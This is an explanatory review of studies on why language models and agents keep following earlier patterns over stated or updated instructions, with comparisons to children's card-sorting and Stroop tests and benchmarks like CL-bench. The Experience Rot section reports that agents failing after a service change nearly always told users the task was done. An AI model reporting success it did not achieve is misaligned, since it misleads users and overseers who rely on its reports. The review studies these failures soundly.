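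On average, the models underestimated how often they would follow the instruction. They predicted that they would follow it in 14 per cent of conversations and did so in 27 per cent. Llama 3.3 also predicted 14 per cent, but followed it in 93 per cent. GPT-5.2's predictions were right in only 45 per cent of cases, which is worse than always predicting "pattern". Opus 4.6's were right in 82 per cent, even though its replies were fairly evenly split and therefore harder to predict.

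Making a prediction also changed how often some models then followed the instruction. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10 to 33 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 41 to 14 per cent. The researchers' question described both options, so it reminded the models of the instruction just before they replied. This reminder was evidently not enough for Sonnet 4.6, which had usually just predicted that it would follow the pattern. That prediction may itself have made it more likely to do so.

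### Telling the model about the planted replies

Camassa and Shiller also tried an instruction that disclosed the set-up. The user explained that they would dictate the assistant's replies for a while, that this would stop at some point, and that the model should take care to output "USA". Five of the six models followed the instruction more often with this hint, including Gemma-3 12B, which rose from 14 to 54 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 7 to 11 per cent.

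The average rose from 40 to 48 per cent, but the margin of error for that change ran from a 25-point fall to a 41-point rise. Much of the uncertainty came from Llama 3.3, which dropped from 100 to 52 per cent. The researchers attribute its drop to noise because they ran only 15 trials at each length, but chance is unlikely to have cut a perfect score over many lengths by about half. The hint may have done some harm by naming the planted word, "EU", and some good by repeating the instruction. GPT-5.2's rate without the hint was 73 per cent here, far above its rate in the main results, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

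### One sentence can undo a definition

A model can stop following an instruction after much less than a run of contrary replies. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's word-redefinition experiment, one ordinary sentence reversed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's preference for the instructed word. This was one of four combinations they tested, pairing each of 30 words with every other in both orders.

| Instruction | Later sentence | Effect on the instructed preference |
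|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The letter eats crumbs" | almost none |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | reversed |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The letter eats crumbs" | reversed |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | weakened |

"The letter eats crumbs" uses "letter" as the name of the animal, which agrees with the instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" and contradicts the instruction to read "mouse" as "letter". "The mouse eats crumbs" uses the animal's usual name, which conflicts directly with calling it a letter. If the instruction is to read "mouse" as "letter", the same sentence shows only that "mouse" has kept its old meaning alongside the new one, so the effect is weaker.

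The model's response depended on how the sentence related to the instruction. Favouring whichever word it had seen last would explain the first three rows of the table but not the fourth, where the sentence contains "mouse" and the probability of "mouse" falls. Goworek and Dubossarsky don't claim, though, that the model represents the four relations internally.

The instruction concerns how to *read* a word, but the test measures which word the model *writes*. One alternative wording told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it used them. The researchers report the same general pattern under that wording, but a model that obeyed it would have kept writing "mouse" for the animal. The study also covers only one fairly small model, which had no chance to reason before answering.

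### When the new instruction comes last

*Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) put the new instruction at the end of a long conversation, as in a real rule change. Liao calls a model's failure to adapt when the user's wishes or the facts have changed "state inertia". The main test model was Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

One set of 200 conversations concerned programming. The user asked for code that used a particular library, had the assistant write the main logic and tests with it, and then told the assistant to switch to another library. Phi-3.5 kept the old implementation in 41.5 per cent of such conversations. The rate was 12 per cent when the update was to replace an insecure database query, and 76 per cent when it was to rewrite a class-based program using pure functions. The second update requires restructuring the whole program, so some of those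 failures are probably due to the size of the task.

Another set, of 140 conversations, established a habit over roughly 20,000 tokens and then reversed it. Phi-3.5 complied with the new instruction in 66 per cent of these, and its results varied widely with the kind of change:

| Old habit | New instruction | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | Country → currency | 95% |
| A = Apple | A = Ant | 95% |
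| 500-word essays | One word only | 45% |
| JSON format | Markdown table | 25% |
| Ordinary description | Never use the letter "e" | 5% |

Avoiding the letter "e" is hard even in a fresh conversation, so the earlier turns don't fully explain the lowest score. The top two rows are closest to a plain rule change, and in both, even a small model nearly always applied the new rule. A long history of following the old rule is therefore not enough to make a model ignore an explicit announcement at the end.

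In another test, repetition alone did cause the same model to miss most updates. Liao gave a variable one value about a hundred times in a text of 16,000 tokens and then updated it once near the end. Phi-3.5 reported the new value in only 27 per cent of cases.

Liao's remedy gives the model extra training on pairs of replies to the same conversation, rewarding the reply that fits the current turn over one taken from earlier in the history. It also changes *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word. The model gives every piece a score, and the remedy subtracts λΔ/τ from it, where Δ is the number of turns back, λ = 0.5 and τ = 8. Text from 16 turns back therefore loses 0.5 × 16/8 = 1 point, which cuts its weight relative to the current turn to e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, of what it would have been. The system prompt, which contains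 the developer's standing instructions, is exempt.

With this treatment, Phi-3.5 found the updated value 78 per cent of the time instead of 27. Other gains were smaller. Compliance in the reversed-habit conversations rose from 66 to 74 per cent, and persistence with old code fell from 41.5 to 37.4 per cent. But on the insecure database queries, persistence rose from 12 to 33 per cent.

Reducing the influence of older turns helps only if the latest turn contains the rule. In Camassa and Shiller's conversations, the instruction was in the user's first message, and the replies that contradicted it came later. The method exempts the system prompt but not the user's first message, so it would weaken the instruction more than the contradictory replies.

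Liao also tried telling Phi-3.5 to put the latest instruction first and ignore outdated information. A judge model compared these replies with those Phi-3.5 gave without the prompt, and preferred them only 44 per cent of the time. Liao takes this as a sign that prompting cannot fully overcome inertia. But the judge assessed the overall quality of the replies, not just whether they followed the update. The prompted model did worse still, at 24 per cent, on a general set of instructions that Liao had not selected for conflicts, so the prompt may have made its replies worse in general.

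### Changes that nobody announces

In some related experiments, the pattern stops being useful but the model isn't told. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) adapts a test from research on infants. An infant who has repeatedly found a toy in place A may keep reaching there after watching someone hide it in place B. In the text version, multiple-choice examples establish a pattern of responses, and then a trivial change in the context makes the pattern misleading. Performance on reasoning tasks fell by as much as 83.3 per cent in models of the time, such as Llama3-8b.

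The result is now mainly of historical interest, and it concerns a different ability. Nobody had given the models a rule to follow, so their errors show that a pattern influenced their answers, but not that they failed to apply a rule they could state. Han and colleagues conclude that the models were about as able as infants to suppress a habitual response. But similar errors can have different causes, and a test of answers alone can't establish that the models and infants erred for the same reason.

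Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, studied unannounced change in a simpler setting. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on numbers instead of language. Each example had two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and an output. The output was w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ in linear sequences and (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²)/√3 in quadratic ones. The weights w₁ and w₂ stayed the same throughout a sequence, and the model had to work them out from the examples to predict the next output.

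Two examples are generally enough to determine two unknown weights, and when the context contained only quadratic examples, the error was close to zero once there were more than two. When linear examples came first, the models did worse on the quadratic function, and more linear examples mostly increased the error. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, each by less than the one before. The same thing happened when the examples switched from quadratic to linear.

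The order of training also affected how well models recovered from a switch. Models that trained on linear functions first and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest after a switch to quadratic examples, but they did much worse after a switch to linear ones. In training, all the examples in a sequence had come from one function, so treating the old examples as relevant was a sound policy there. Rød and colleagues caution that their results aren't a direct claim about large language models. Agents with out-of-date experience face a similar problem in realistic settings, since they too must notice a change before they can adapt.

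### Whether the pattern shows what the user wants

Following the pattern is arguably often reasonable. If a user asks for Russian, receives French 43 times and never complains, a person in the assistant's place might well conclude that French is fine. People do revise instructions in light of later remarks, as in Goworek and Dubossarsky's example of someone who says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left. The reasoning in Hermes-4's trace about French was much the same.

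This defence doesn't apply to Liao's conversations, where the new instruction is the last thing the user says and nothing afterwards casts doubt on it. It is more plausible for Camassa and Shiller's, but several of their results are hard to reconcile with it. Four models followed the instruction half the time or less after one planted fixed reply, and a single mistake by the assistant is weak evidence that the user has changed their mind. The user's silence also means the same thing whether the replies are single words or whole sentences. If GPT-5.2 had been inferring the user's wishes from that silence, it is not obvious why it would follow the instruction 17 per cent of the time in one case and 79 or 94 per cent in the other. And someone who asks for each question to be classified as science or humanities is unlikely to want "economics" as the answer to a question about chemistry.

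The effect of reasoning also counts against the defence. If a careful reading of the conversation favoured the pattern, models that reasoned should have followed it more often, but they followed it much less. In the "USA" trace, Hermes-4 correctly identified what the user wanted, then wrote "EU". The hint about dictated replies included an explicit reason to disregard the pattern, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma-3 27B still failed in more than half of their conversations.

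Reinterpretation may still explain some of the failures. A model could reasonably doubt that a user wants to read "The earth is flat" in reply to every question, and so drop that instruction sooner. This would fit the results for Opus 4.6. Camassa and Shiller asked the models what they would do, not what the user wanted, so the models' predictions don't show whether they had reinterpreted the request. A variant in which the user objected to each planted reply ("No, in Russian, please") would remove the ambiguity of the user's silence. If a model then said that the user wanted Russian but still wrote French, it would be failing to apply a rule it could state, not reading the request differently.

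## Psychological tests of following an instruction against a habit

Three-year-old children often answer questions about a new rule correctly and then act on the old one. Psychologists test this with the Dimensional Change Card Sort, best known from a 1996 study by Zelazo, Frye and Rapus. *Helping children apply their knowledge to their behavior on a dimension-switching task* (Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond, 2003) describes a typical session. The child has two boxes, one showing a red truck and the other a blue star, and cards that show either a blue truck or a red star. Each card matches one box in colour and the other in shape, so sorting by colour always puts it in a different box from sorting by shape.

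The child first sorts by shape without difficulty. The experimenter then announces the colour game and asks where the red ones and the blue ones go. Three-year-olds point to the right boxes, but when the experimenter hands them a blue truck and says "Here is a blue one", they put it with the red truck.

Children who fail the test repeat the error on card after card, even if the experimenter goes over the new rules each time. Feedback helps, but many children still use the old rule after hearing that it is wrong. In one experiment, children watched a puppet switch correctly and told the puppet it was wrong. They apparently thought the old box was the right one, which a failure to control their own hand movements wouldn't explain. Children typically pass by age five.

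Psychologists disagree about the cause. *The Development of Executive Function in Early Childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) attributes the error to the complexity of the rules. On their theory, a three-year-old can remember the colour rules and the shape rules, but can't yet form a higher rule for choosing between them according to the game. Limited memory is an unlikely explanation, since children of this age usually managed four rules at once if the rules didn't conflict.

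Kirkham and colleagues blame "attentional inertia", in which a child who has learned to treat a card as a truck goes on seeing it as a truck. They gave 119 three- and four-year-olds either the standard test or one of three variants. In one variant, the child, rather than the experimenter, named the colour or shape of each card, and most three-year-olds then succeeded. In another, the sorted cards stayed face up, so the old way of sorting remained in view, and four-year-olds did worse than in the standard test. Adults also slow down when they switch from one dimension to the other, although they can form the higher rule.

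The two accounts are now more similar. In further experiments, Zelazo and colleagues found signs that the old rules stay active after the switch, and they revised their theory to include this.

The children's correct answers may also be weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. "Where do the blue ones go?" involves no conflict, because it doesn't mention shape and only one box has anything blue on it. When experimenters asked "Where do the blue trucks go?", three-year-olds also gave the wrong answer in words. So part of the gap between stating the rule and applying it came from the question being easier than the sorting task. Testers make the same unequal comparison when they ask a language model to repeat a new rule and then check whether it applies the rule.

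### Brain damage and goal neglect

Neurologists use a harder sorting task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The cards differ in the number, colour and shape of their symbols, and the patient must discover the sorting rule by trial and error. After a run of correct answers, the examiner changes the rule without announcing it. Brenda Milner reported in 1963 that patients with frontal lobe damage often kept using the old rule even when told their answers were wrong. Later studies disagree on how specific this failure is to frontal damage. Zelazo and colleagues cite *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients* (Stuss, Levine and colleagues, 2000) as evidence for Milner's result, and a 1991 study by Anderson, Damasio and colleagues as evidence against it.

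The examiner never states the new rule, so a patient can fail by not working it out. The same problem affects the text version for language models in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025). The models were told that the rule would change, but not when or to what. Six open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters sorted 27 to 44 per cent of cards correctly, against 70 to 80 per cent for typical adults. Between 31 and 50 per cent of their answers followed the previous rule. But their accuracy didn't improve as a rule stayed in force longer, which suggests that they hardly learned the rules from feedback.

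*Goal neglect* is closer to failing to apply a stated rule. John Duncan and colleagues used the term in 1996 for disregarding a requirement despite understanding and remembering it. Their participants watched pairs of letters and digits appear side by side and read aloud the letters on one side. Late in each trial, a plus sign meant they should watch the right side, and a minus sign meant the left. Some people repeatedly ignored the sign but could explain afterwards what it meant. Most of them had frontal lobe damage or scored low on tests of general reasoning.

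One explanation for this neglect is that the goal is too weakly active to guide behaviour. Another is that the person never assembles the instructions into a complete plan. Duncan's group later found more neglect when the initial instructions contained more requirements, even when the extra ones didn't apply to the trials that followed. This favours the second explanation, since the trials themselves were equally demanding.

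### Colour words in long lists

In the Stroop test, people see colour words printed in coloured ink and name the ink colour. If "BLUE" appears in red, the answer is "red". People are so practised at reading that mismatched words slow them down, but they still answer accurately. Language models have presumably had far more training in reading words than in naming colours.

In 2026, Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan published a Stroop study of language models in PNAS Nexus. They showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images containing 1 to 40 words. The journal's press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, gives GPT-4o's accuracy on mismatched words as 91 per cent for lists of five, 57 per cent for ten and 15 per cent for forty. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* gives 22 per cent for twenty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76 per cent for twenty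 words but 24 per cent for forty. People stay at around 95 per cent even in tests lasting up to an hour.

A crowded image could be hard to read whether or not the words conflict with the colours, so the researchers also tested rows of the letter X, matched in length to the colour words. According to heise's *Stroop effect*, the models named the colours of these rows without error, so they could pick out forty colours in an image and list them in order. The researchers also used office words, which have a meaning but don't name a competing colour, and the models did better on neutral items than on mismatched ones. On matching colour words, heise reports a drop at forty, so longer lists reduced accuracy somewhat even without conflict, but much less than on mismatched words.

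The errors also suggest that the models were reading. On lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to nearly zero. A model that couldn't see the colours and guessed among five would be right about a fifth of the time. To score near zero, it must be giving some other answer systematically, and Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports that the models went back to reading the words. (Dolan's figures for long lists, 1 per cent for GPT-4o and 10 for Claude, probably come from these mixed lists.)

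Poor vision is thus an unlikely cause, but weak control isn't the only other explanation. The models wrote their answers as a list, so once a model had slipped into reading a few words, its list contained a pattern of reading that could make further slips more likely. In a mixed list, correct answers to matching items also fit that pattern. The rows of X can't rule this out, because they contain no words to read. Testers could show the same forty-word image but ask about one word at a time, each in a fresh conversation. If accuracy stayed high, the problem would be the length of the answer, not the length of the list in the image.

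People may have a related difficulty with Stroop lists that mix words that match their ink color with words that don't. Those with low working memory capacity make more errors when most of the words match, apparently because matching words don't remind them of the instruction to name the ink color.

In January 2025, the researchers showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten colour words printed in mismatched colours. It identified the Stroop test but got only seven of the ten colours right, so knowing about the test evidently didn't prevent errors. This was a single conversation, though, and the researchers gave the model no instructions about which task to perform.

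In September 2025, the researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a smaller sample and found only "slight" improvements, according to the paper as quoted by TechRadar. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports that these models also scored near zero on mixed lists, but the journal's release describes their results only as "similar". In its "Thinking" mode, GPT-5 could write and run a program that named the colours perfectly.

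Patel told Dolan that using code or written reasoning avoids the test, as a person would by blurring their vision so they couldn't read the words. The objection is fair if the aim is to find out whether the network can suppress reading by itself. But the program would have given a user the ink colours they asked for, so using it counts as following the instruction.

The paper's abstract calls transformer attention "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts over long contexts. Patel is more cautious in his remarks, saying, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task." He expects that models could handle longer lists reliably with more training data, but by learning this particular task rather than acquiring a general form of control.

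### Stroop and flanker tests in text

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models on 13 psychological tasks and compared their results with published human results. Its Stroop task used only text, with a written colour label in place of the ink, and the model had to give the label and ignore the word.

| | Matching | Mismatched | Answered with the word, when mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
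| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

When the word conflicted with the label, the models' accuracy fell by 37 percentage points and people's fell by 5. The models gave the word in about five in six of their errors, so the average model failed mostly by reading the word rather than by answering at random.

The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters did much better. Their accuracy fell by about 4 points more than people's, and a difference of zero was within the margin of error. Only three of the nine had a larger fall than people. Greater size may help, but Hou and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and the effect of conflict across all 54 models. They tested no closed models, such as GPT-4o or Claude. They also didn't test people on the text version, so the human results used for comparison come from a test with real colours.

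Of the 54 models, 51 passed a minimal check based on the matching items. A model can pass by reading the word and ignoring the label, so the check, like asking a three-year-old where the blue ones go, doesn't establish understanding of the task.

In the flanker task, another classic test, the test-taker responds to the middle item in a row. In de Langis and colleagues' version, the models had to answer "A" if the middle letter was X or C and "L" if it was B or V. The outer letters in "XXCXX" have the same answer as the middle one, while those in "BBCBB" have the opposite answer. The models were nearly perfect when the answers matched but scored only about 40 to 60 per cent when they conflicted, while people score 93 to 96 per cent.

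With two possible answers, guessing gives 50 per cent, and always following the outer letters would give zero. The models' averages therefore don't show that the outer letters determined their answers. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have had trouble finding the centre. A row such as "##C##", in which the outer symbols correspond to neither answer, would help to distinguish the two explanations. If a model failed there too, its problem would be finding the centre rather than ignoring the outer letters.

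CogBattery's flanker task used arrows. Conflicting arrows raised the models' errors by 12.5 points and people's by 5.9, but the margin of error on that difference included zero, so the overall result was inconclusive. The effect was clearly larger than in people only for the 18 models that did reliably better than chance when the arrows agreed.

Another task tested the ability to withhold a response. The models had to write "PRESS" for one colour word and "WITHHOLD" otherwise. None of the nine larger models ever pressed when it should have withheld, while people did so 21 per cent of the time. This is evidence against the idea that language models are generally unable to hold back a response, but it doesn't establish that they have better self-control than people, because people had to react quickly and the models didn't.

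### Being told not to mention a word

An instruction to avoid something has to name it, and naming it may make it more likely to come up. People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, particularly when they are distracted. Psychologists call this *ironic rebound*.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for the same effect in nine open models, using about 5,000 prompts. Each prompt contained a topic, such as a trip to Paris, and an instruction not to mention a particular word, such as "Eiffel", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then measured the probability that the model gave to the forbidden word.

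In most models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest intervening texts. Text related to the topic produced the strongest rebound, and repetition produced the weakest. One printed example of repetition includes the instruction itself, which could explain why repetition helped. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed little or no rebound.

Mann and colleagues express the change in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability. If a word's chance of coming next rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the rebound is one bit, but the model will still hardly ever write the word. The experiment measured these probabilities, not how often the models broke the instruction in a written answer. Several of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small, had also never been trained to follow instructions, so it would be no surprise if they ignored one.

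It is also unclear whether the prohibition caused the rise. Language models tend to repeat words that have appeared recently, and the neutral prompts omitted the word along with the instruction. A better control would mention the word without forbidding it, such as by saying that the guidebook has a photograph of the Eiffel. If that raised the probability just as much, the rebound would not be due to negation.

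The comparison with people has another problem. According to the human theory, the greatest load should produce the greatest rebound, but this measure can hardly show that. Mann and colleagues defined the baseline as the average probability after the longest texts, which impose the greatest load, so the average rebound after those texts is zero by definition.

### Keeping to a description that no longer holds

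Models can also rely too much on a stated rule. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, had four models play 80 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, choosing in each round whether to face Sam or Alex. In the first 40 rounds, the better opponent gave them a 70 per cent chance of winning, 15 per cent of a tie and 15 per cent of losing. The researchers then reversed the odds without telling the models.

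In half the conditions, the prompt also contained a description such as "Sam is not very good at this game", which fitted the results at first but became misleading after the reversal. GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash all showed what Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt call insensitivity to the changed payoffs, though Gemini and Claude adapted better than GPT 5.2 and Grok. The effect of extended reasoning varied by model.

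Behavioural psychologists have documented the same tendency in people, who adjust more slowly to changed rewards when they were told how a task works than when they learned it by experience. This is partly reasonable. If Sam is a weak player, a few losses to Sam may be bad luck, and the description is a good reason to wait for more evidence. The model is making a mistake only if it keeps choosing Sam long after the losses have outweighed the description.

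The result suggests that language models do not always favour patterns over statements. GPT-5.2 usually copied Camassa and Shiller's fixed replies when it answered without reasoning, but in the game it was among the slowest models to change its behaviour in response to a pattern of results. A model can continue a run of "EU" replies by copying, whereas to learn from wins and losses it has to count them and draw a conclusion. A model that copies readily but learns poorly from outcomes could fail in both experiments.

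### What the likeness to people supports

Saying that a model fails "like a three-year-old" doesn't explain why it fails. Similar errors can have different causes, a problem Han and colleagues' comparison with infants also raised, and psychologists still disagree about whether children fail the card-sorting task because they lack a higher rule or because they can't redirect their attention. Using the word "attention" for both children and models doesn't explain the failure either. *Opening the Window of the Mind* (2026) describes the resemblance between attention in transformers and selective attention in people as superficial, because models have no perceptual organs and don't direct their attention intentionally.

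Hou and colleagues looked more directly for a shared structure among the tests. If Stroop, flanker and similar tests all draw on one capacity for control, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. They grouped the 13 tasks by the ability psychologists think they measure, such as working memory or cognitive control, and checked whether this helped to predict a model's scores. The grouping did not reliably improve the predictions, and about 15 per cent of random groupings did at least as well. In a sample of 345 people, tasks within a group correlated more strongly than tasks from different groups, but the difference between people and models was within the margin of error. A poor Stroop score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks "executive control" in general.

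Researchers could make a stronger comparison by changing the test in the ways that help or hinder children and checking whether models respond similarly. They could have a model name the relevant feature before each answer, as the children did when they labelled the cards, or hide its earlier answers, like turning the sorted cards face down. Similar results could still have different causes. Written reasoning helped the two models that Camassa and Shiller tested with it, much as labelling helped the three-year-olds, but perhaps for a different reason, since a model's written reasoning also becomes part of its context.

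## Invented rule books, updated services and deployed assistants

Workplace rules usually come in long documents, such as policy manuals or software reference pages, so an assistant must find the relevant rule before it can follow it. CL-bench, a set of tests from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, measures how well models find and apply rules and facts that are new to them. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts prepare 500 bodies of text and 1,899 tasks based on them. Some experts invented their material, such as the laws and court precedents of a fictional country. Others altered real documents, for example by changing a mathematical definition, or chose specialist sources that models were unlikely to know well.

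Models can solve very few of these tasks from memory. When the researchers removed the accompanying texts from 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9 per cent of them. With the texts, it solved 23.7 per cent of all tasks, the highest score among the ten models tested, which averaged 17.2 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore describes CL-bench as a measure of learning from context rather than recall.

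The 566 tasks on rule systems most closely resemble a rule change. They cover new games, mathematical systems, programming languages, regulations and technical standards. The table shows results for six of the ten models, including the share of failed answers that contained each of two kinds of error.

| Model | All tasks solved | Rule-system tasks solved | Context ignored | Context misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
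| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 23.7% | 55% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 19.0% | 56% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 17.2% | 59% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 17.7% | 56% | 66% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1% | 15.6% | 65% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.8% | 66% | 60% |

The ten models averaged 17.3 per cent on rule systems, about the same as on the rest of the test. Results varied much more within the category. Every model solved over 29 per cent of the tasks on legal and regulatory texts, but most solved less than 15 per cent of those on mathematical systems. Dou and colleagues compare the legal texts to reference manuals, in which a model mainly has to locate a provision and apply it. With an unfamiliar mathematical system, the model probably has to do most of the work after it finds the rule.

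An answer "ignored" the context if it left out relevant material, and "misused" it if it applied the material incorrectly. Many answers did both. GPT-5.1's two rates add up to 117 per cent, so at least 17 per cent of its failed answers did. Models with higher scores tended to ignore the context less often, but they misused it about as often as the others.

Neither category shows whether a model reverted to a rule it had learned in training. If a task included an invented tax, a model could misuse the text by charging the real-world rate or by making an arithmetic error. Much of the invented material also didn't compete with any rule the model already knew. The published scores don't separate invented texts from altered ones, so they can't show how often an old rule interfered.

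One failed answer does look like a gap between recognising a rule and acting on it. The task supplied a manual for a fictional drone delivery service, and the user demanded an urgent delivery of hazardous goods using a function that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contained no such function. But the safe alternative it wrote left out the compulsory request for airspace clearance, even though its explanation cited an error code that apparently concerned that step. The alternative also omitted the drone's number and the destination. The answer passed two of the four grading checks.

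### What the strict scoring does to the results

Each CL-bench task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no checks, and an answer counts as solved only if it passes all of them. If a model passed each check independently with probability p, it would solve a task of average length with probability p^16.6. Small differences in p then produce large differences in the final score:

| Chance of passing each check | Chance of solving the task |
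|---|---|
| 99% | 85% |
| 95% | 43% |
| 92% | 25% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 63.4% | 0.05% |

A model could therefore get more than nine details in ten right and still have a score like GPT-5.1's. But the calculation is only an illustration, because real checks aren't independent. A model that misreads a central rule will fail several checks at once, and some tasks are much easier than others. Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, a page that collects scores from other sources, lists six systems built on GPT-5-mini. The best passed 63.4 per cent of checks and solved 26 per cent of tasks, but would have solved only about one task in 2,000 if the checks were independent. If Wizwand's figures are right, GPT-5.1 may also have passed far fewer than 92 per cent of its checks.

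Some of the checks concern presentation, so an answer with the right substance could fail on formatting alone. About 35 per cent of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke a formatting instruction. GPT-5.1 also did the grading. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max agreed with over 90 per cent of its decisions, as did people who reviewed 100 of them, but an error rate of even several per cent matters when the best model solves only 24 per cent of tasks. Dou and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows what a careful reader would score.

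Length accounts for some of the difficulty. Most models solved roughly 25 to 35 per cent of tasks when the text was under 4,000 tokens, and 5 to 10 per cent when it was over 32,000. Longer reasoning helped most models slightly. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2 per cent of tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 23.7 per cent at its highest, while GPT-5.2 gained little or nothing on several kinds of task.

Few later scores are available. LLM Stats' *CL-bench*, another score-listing page, gives MiniMax M3 20.5 per cent as of June 2026, but the developer reported that score and nobody has verified it. It is lower than GPT-5.1's, though one result from a mid-sized model is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

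### A calendar that renames a field

Software agents face new rules whenever a service they use changes. Suppose an agent schedules meetings through a calendar service, listing the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests", but the agent's next request still uses "attendees". The service ignores the unknown field and creates a meeting with no participants, and the agent tells the user that the meeting is arranged.

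In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They built small calendar, task-list and mail services, each in two versions that differed in one detail. After an agent successfully completed a task on one version, it received a similar task in the same conversation, on either the same version or the other one. In a third condition, the agent did only the final task. The six models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash.

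The main comparisons used five changes. Three were visible in the tool's definition, a short description of its fields that the model receives along with the tool:

- "attendees" became "guests";
- an end time became a duration in minutes;
- the priority labels "urgent" to "low" became "p0" to "p3".

The other two changes altered what a number meant. Priority 1 came to mean the lowest priority instead of the highest, and day 0 came to mean Sunday instead of Monday. The definition looked the same after these changes, but the agent could find the new meaning by searching the service's documentation. The researchers also ran every change in reverse.

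Agents with no earlier task succeeded 88 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of change. Those whose earlier task had used the current version always succeeded. Success fell to 46 per cent after one correctly completed task on the old version, 33 per cent after three and 26 per cent after ten.

The visible changes are the best evidence about stated rules, because the current field was in the agent's context when it wrote the old one. In those cases, 69 per cent of first requests used the old form. Some agents then inspected the result and corrected their request, which brought the success rate to 49 per cent. In one run, a GLM-5.3-Flash agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition, but kept using it because "the tool accepted duration_minutes before". That would be reasonable with a service that rejected invalid requests, but these services never did, so acceptance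 was no evidence that a request had worked.

In 347 of the 348 failed runs with full documentation, the agent ended by telling the user that the task was done.

Agents did better with notes on their earlier experience than with the earlier conversation itself. In a version where the final task depended on information from the earlier one, agents succeeded 47 per cent of the time with the old conversation in view and 72 per cent with a memory file they had written. Many of the files recorded the outdated field or value, but agents with notes also searched the documentation more often. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the extra searching explains the difference.

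### Announcing an update without saying what changed

In one condition, the researchers added a version number and this notice: "The service was updated on 2026-03-01; see the reference documentation for details." Success rose only from 46 to 50 per cent.

This notice announced a change and gave agents a place to look, but it left out the new rule, including "guests" and the new order of priorities. An agent could apply the current rule only if it noticed the new definition or searched the documentation. Few searched, although the share that did so before making a change rose from 4 to 7 per cent. Agents therefore failed mainly because they didn't investigate.

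Xu and colleagues also put the notice in an unhelpful place, the tool descriptions, away from the user's request. When they put the full current documentation there instead, agents still succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, so the notice's small effect may be due partly to its position and partly to its vagueness. To help separate these causes, researchers could put the notice in the user's message and test two versions, one with the same vague wording and one that tells the agent to use "guests" instead of "attendees".

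### Where a reminder works

Where the researchers placed the same text made a large difference. The table shows how often agents with out-of-date experience succeeded with each item in each place. A dash marks an untested combination.

| Added text | System prompt | Tool descriptions | User's final message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current documentation | 54% | 55% | 99% |
| Instruction to check the documentation | 29% | – | 99% |
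| Version number and update notice | – | 50% | – |

The 99 per cent for documentation in the final message is the clearest result on whether these agents could apply the new rule. They could still have copied the same earlier request, but nearly all of them followed the new rule when it came with the task. Liao's results were similar for simple changes announced at the end of a long conversation.

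Putting the instruction to check the documentation in the system prompt raised the share of first requests in the old form to 96 per cent, from 80 per cent without the instruction. Agents obeyed it in 98 per cent of the earlier tasks but only 4 per cent of the final ones, even though the wording applied to every request. They probably did not check again because they had already read the old documentation, which was still in their context. Before one final task, GLM-5.3-Flash reasoned that it could search again but already knew the format.

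Success rates varied widely between models around the average of 29 per cent. Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded every time and GLM-5.3-Flash 58 per cent of the time, while the other four succeeded 13 per cent of the time or less. MiniMax-M3's success rate rose from zero with the instruction in the system prompt to 98 per cent with it in the final message.

Unlike the system prompt, the final message is the most recent text, contains the request, and arrives after the earlier task. Developers also place some reminders between the conversation and the user's request, and testing that arrangement could show whether being recent is enough.

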